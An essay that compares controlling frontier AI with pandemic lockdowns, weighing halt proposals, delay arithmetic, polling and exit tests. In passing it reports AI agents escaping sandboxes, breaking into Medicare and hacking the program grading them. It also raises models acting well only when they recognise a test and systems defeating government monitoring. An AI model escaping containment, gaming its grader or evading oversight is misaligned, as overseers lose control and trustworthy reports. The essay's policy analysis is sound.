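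DeepSeek also published the model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far such models trail the best closed ones. The average lag was about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The lag in hacking ability was six to seven months in October 2026, but that is a different measure and doesn't show that the gap is widening. As of August 2025, models that run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models within a year.

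Six months is a short time if the ability is dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI's researchers reported that an open Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could turn Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. Governments cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

AI can therefore become more concentrated and more widespread at the same time. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about seventeenfold in two years, and hardly anyone can afford to compete at that level. Meanwhile, any particular ability keeps getting cheaper. If only models far beyond today's best are dangerous, governments may need to deal with only a handful of companies for years. If the danger begins at a fixed level that models have almost reached, the number of people who can reach it will grow every year.

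Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition that controlled the chips could be reasonably confident of preventing the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and perhaps quite a bit longer, but is much more doubtful that it could do so for decades. Lockdowns had an advantage here, because governments rarely needed to keep them up for more than a few months at a time.

Legal limits based on compute can also go out of date quickly. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, adds that many took far fewer. A threshold that seemed high in 2025 could therefore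 miss some of the models legislators meant to cover.

### What can people see, and when?

A government that imposed a lockdown soon found out whether it was working. People who caught the virus usually fell ill after about five days, and most of those who died did so within a few weeks. Official counts missed many cases and deaths, but governments could still see when hospitals were full.

Damage from AI is often harder to see than damage from a virus. OpenAI discovered its agent's break-in at Medicare only when it reviewed old records. If a company lays off a thousand people and mentions AI, economists can argue for years about whether AI was the reason or an excuse. In March 2020, many governments waited for deaths before they acted, which was too late, but they could still lock down. In the worst case for AI, in which people lose control of a very capable system, a government that waited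 that long would also be too late and might not get a second chance.

People outside AI companies also learn late what AI can do. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published measurements of three internal models from August, September and November. None was publicly available, and the November model was well ahead of Anthropic's best released model, 机器之心 reported. Until then, outsiders had been debating how fast AI should advance without knowing how capable these models were.

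Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that the world "can’t see what’s going on inside AI labs". It proposes three public measures: how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. If every laboratory published these figures, governments would have something a little like daily case counts, but the figures would measure conditions that make harm more likely rather than harm itself. In a pandemic, the equivalent would be counting train passengers, which is useful but doesn't show how many people are ill.

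AI is easier to control in one respect. Nobody could study the coronavirus before it infected people, whereas a developer can run a new model thousands of times in a sealed environment and examine its internal calculations. But a model might behave well only because it has recognised the test, and researchers have no reliable way to rule that out. They also understand much less of what they find inside a model than doctors understood of what they found in the early outbreak.

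### Nobody wanted the virus

No government gained anything by letting the virus spread, whereas AI brings income, may bring new medicines and gives armies an advantage. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year.

Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, concludes that the world has probably lost the political capacity to stop AI development. Amir considers a proposal for a handful of developers to slow work on only the most capable systems once AI passes an agreed danger threshold. Amir thinks even this would fail because states associate AI with their survival, and each would have to slow down without knowing whether its rival had.

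This is a strong argument about rival states, but comparing AI with the virus is slightly misleading. In lockdowns, governments took away things people valued enormously, including their work, their children's schooling, weddings, and in many cases a last visit to a dying parent. A halt to frontier training would leave people with the AI they already use and deprive them of improvements they have never seen, which is a kind of loss most people mind less, even when it is larger.

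The loss from delaying AI could be very large. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2026 analysis Carlsmith discusses, considers only the interests of people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives, every year of delay means that some of them die before they can benefit. Another year of delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than the risk of dying from something else in that year. Bostrom concludes that a delay of a few years at most is usually best for them, even if the initial danger is very high, because the value of waiting depends on how fast the danger falls.

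How long a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on the yearly risk of death. Bostrom assumes that people have about 40 years left on average, which makes the risk 2.5% a year. Carlsmith thinks this is too high and uses 0.75%, since about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. As an illustration, if the risk of catastrophe is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the first year of delay reduces the risk by 2 percentage points. Even that year isn't quite worthwhile by Bostrom's figure, but delay remains worthwhile for nine or ten years by Carlsmith's.

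Carlsmith also objects to leaving out future generations. For humanity as a whole, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation in the meantime. Carlsmith puts this risk at roughly 0.1% a year, which would make a delay worthwhile for about 28 years in the same example. This assumes a halt that works perfectly everywhere, and nobody has measured how fast safety research reduces the risk from AI. Still, the calculation is a useful corrective both to people who would halt AI over a tiny risk without asking whether the delay reduces it and to those who treat any delay as a disaster.

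### Who would pay for a halt?

The lockdowns caused some hardship for almost everyone and great hardship for many. A halt to frontier AI training would barely affect most people's daily lives, so it would probably meet less public resistance.

American polls support this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey of 2,140 adults in which 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% chose "too quickly", as did 54% of Republicans. About eight in ten adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Only about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

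However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, another September poll, found that Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it. Both polls came just after the heads of the leading laboratories had publicly called for a slower pace, and respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree. Support for lockdowns was also high at first, but it fell as people began to feel the hardship they caused. Both polls asked only Americans, so they don't show what people in China think.

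A halt would cost the companies and their investors far more. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. In 2025 it used roughly half its compute for research and training and half for serving users. If that split holds, a halt would leave about $25 billion of its annual spending without its intended use. OpenAI could use some of those chips to serve more customers, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute doesn't go to frontier developers, so most data centres would still have work. But share prices depend on what investors expect from future models. Many ordinary people own those shares through their pensions, so they would lose money too, though less visibly than in 2020.

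Small groups with a lot to lose often defeat large groups with a little to gain. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965: each member of the small group has good reason to pay for lobbyists, while everyone in the large group can leave the effort to someone else. A few AI companies and their suppliers make up the small group here, and the 64% of Americans who think AI is moving too fast make up the large one.

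The large group sometimes wins. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, German public opinion turned sharply against nuclear power. Within months the government decided to close every reactor, though they had supplied more than a fifth of the country's electricity. The last three shut in April 2023. But Germany could replace the electricity from other sources, and its neighbours gained no military advantage over it by keeping their reactors.

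Governments paid for a lot of cooperation during the pandemic. Britain covered 80% of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, up to £2,500 a month. Paying the shareholders of some of the world's richest companies to accept a halt to AI development would be much harder to defend to voters, even if it was the cheapest way to get one.

### Halt first, test later

Advocates of a halt who cite the pandemic want governments to handle AI as they did the virus, first stopping everything while nobody can tell what is dangerous, then switching to narrower rules once tests exist.

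An example with invented numbers illustrates when a halt on building new models should end. Suppose companies plan ten models. Nine are safe and worth 1 unit each, the tenth would do 50 units of harm, and nobody knows which one it is. Building all ten yields 9 − 50 = −41, while a halt yields 0, so the halt is better. Now suppose researchers develop a test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time but also blocks a fifth of the safe ones. Building only the models that pass yields 7.2 − 5 = 2.2 on average, so the halt should end. If the test caught a dangerous model only 80% of the time, the average would be 7.2 − 10 = −2.8, and the halt should continue.

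The conclusion depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do. If it would do only 5 units of harm, there is no case for a halt. If it would do 1,000 units, a test that blocks the same number of safe models would have to catch more than 99% of dangerous ones to be better than a halt, so people who fear extinction would need an almost perfect test.

Nobody knows how to prove that a test catches nearly all dangerous AI systems. Laboratories could try their coronavirus tests on samples from people known to be ill. To be 95% confident that an AI test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous systems, researchers would have to try it on about 300 such systems without a miss. They can create test cases by deliberately training models to misbehave, and some do, but a model that became dangerous by accident might look quite different.

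Critics are right to ask when an AI halt would end. Governments could set conditions for ending lockdowns more easily because infections rose and fell within weeks. In April 2020, Britain published five conditions for easing its lockdown, including a sustained fall in deaths. In May, Germany told districts to consider new restrictions if they had more than 50 new infections per 100,000 people in a week. Vaccines then let governments end restrictions in a way most people could accept. An AI halt has no agreed equivalent of either the infection threshold or the vaccine.

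A proposal for the weekly figure does exist. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responds to a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on "pretraining loss". This measures how badly a model predicts text before its later training, so a lower loss usually means a more capable model. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. The result would be a series of short pauses, each ending when the laboratory met that condition.

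Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea of a shared measure but saw serious flaws in this one. It ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It is also easy to game, and a limit on it would push companies to do more of their training in the later stage. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was also unsure about the measure but thought it much better than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration comes from greater efficiency. Even a perfect measure would only establish where to stop, and the laboratories would still have to agree on how good monitoring must be before they go on.

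Carlsmith, too, prefers repeated checks to one long pause, and warns against demanding something like a formal proof of safety before development resumes. Within one country, a regulator could review each company's evidence and keep its secrets from competitors. This is much harder between rival countries. If the United States had to show an international body how its next model worked, it would assume that China would soon know as well, and any secret Chinese project would benefit. Carlsmith has no full solution to this. A simple ban avoids the problem because nobody has to approve anything, but it provides no way to resume development.

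The other common objection to a pause is that safety researchers need strong models to study. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a stronger one, and researchers can't find out without building the stronger model. Before about 2020 there were no very capable general models, and much of the work on AI safety was theoretical. Critics of a pause think that work achieved little and expect the same of safety research done during a pause.

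This objection is weaker than it was a few years ago. Today's models are strong enough to break into government websites, and researchers are nowhere near fully understanding them, so there would be years of work to do on existing systems. Carlsmith thinks a halt should be used mainly to let AI systems do much of that work, which means the rules would have to leave researchers enough compute. Governments could also allow a few secure laboratories to study stronger models, just as vaccine developers kept handling live virus during lockdowns. But those laboratories would need better security than OpenAI had in 2026, when agents escaped from its sandboxes twice.

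People also disagree about when to begin a halt. People who want to wait say that later models will be more useful for safety research, and that the public will tolerate only a limited amount of halting. People who want to start now say that stopping takes time and that governments get better at it with practice. The pandemic partly supports both views. Governments acted faster against later variants than against the first wave, but by then many people were tired of restrictions and some legislatures had taken powers away.

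A halt might also be too easy to continue. People felt the hardship of lockdowns every day, so they pushed governments to end them. An AI halt would cause little hardship that people noticed day to day, and a regulator whose only job was to prevent disasters would have little reason to approve anything risky. Opponents think this happened with nuclear power in several countries. The pressure to resume would come from companies and rival states instead, and they might succeed whether or not the tests were ready.

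### Rules that people can plan around

A virus changes through random copying errors, and the versions that spread best become the most common. Omicron came to infect many vaccinated people in this way, without any intention to evade vaccines. An AI company can deliberately respond to a new regulation by hiring lawyers or moving abroad.

Companies adapt to controls on AI. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on performance and on the speed of their connections to other chips. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers a modified chip, the A800, with connections slow enough to stay under the limit. The government took a year to close the loophole. States adapt as well. Amir points out that within a year of the controls, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC was supplying a Huawei phone with chips that the controls were supposed to stop it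 from making.

Even so, the controls may have widened the gap between American and Chinese models. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14 months. But a rule for AI needs constant revision, because people are working full time on getting around it.

Secret research on algorithms is the most worrying way around a limit on compute. Carlsmith thinks that ruling it out would require frighteningly intrusive surveillance, even within one country. Governments that traced infections also collected sensitive data, and some misused it, but they did not need to know what people were thinking about at work.

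AI systems may also come to work against the rules. OpenAI's agents have already tried to hack the program that was grading them. Understanding a government's monitoring and deliberately defeating it would take more than this, and there is still little evidence that an AI system could do it. If such systems appear, they would adapt faster than a company and could copy themselves like a virus.

AI is easier to control than the coronavirus in one respect, because the people involved can respond to threats and offers. Companies want licences, customers and good relations with governments, and states want security. Anthropic disagreed with the order to withdraw its models but obeyed it within hours.

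Amir therefore wants rules that each side would follow for its own benefit, whatever the other did. One is a direct line between major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm. Another is that a human must authorise any use of lethal force. Neither would slow the development of frontier AI. The direct line seems right, since neither side wants to start a war by mistake. The authorisation rule is less convincing, because a commander whose weapons can fire without waiting for permission may win the exchange, and may therefore want the rule to bind only the enemy.

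| Difference | Does it make AI easier or harder to control than a virus? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Easier for now, though one holdout can be enough and the advantage shrinks as abilities get cheaper | Strong on today's concentration, moderate on how long it will last |
| Visibility | Harder, although developers can study a model before they release it | Moderate, from a few documented incidents and no catastrophe |
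| Benefit | Harder, above all between rival states | Strong that companies and states want AI, weak on the value of future models |
| Who pays | Easier with the public, harder with companies and investors | Moderate on American opinion, weak on how people would react to a real halt |
| Exit | Harder | Strong that no agreed test exists, weak on how long one would take |
| Adversary | Harder to stay ahead of, but open to threats and bargains | Strong for companies and states, weak for AI systems |
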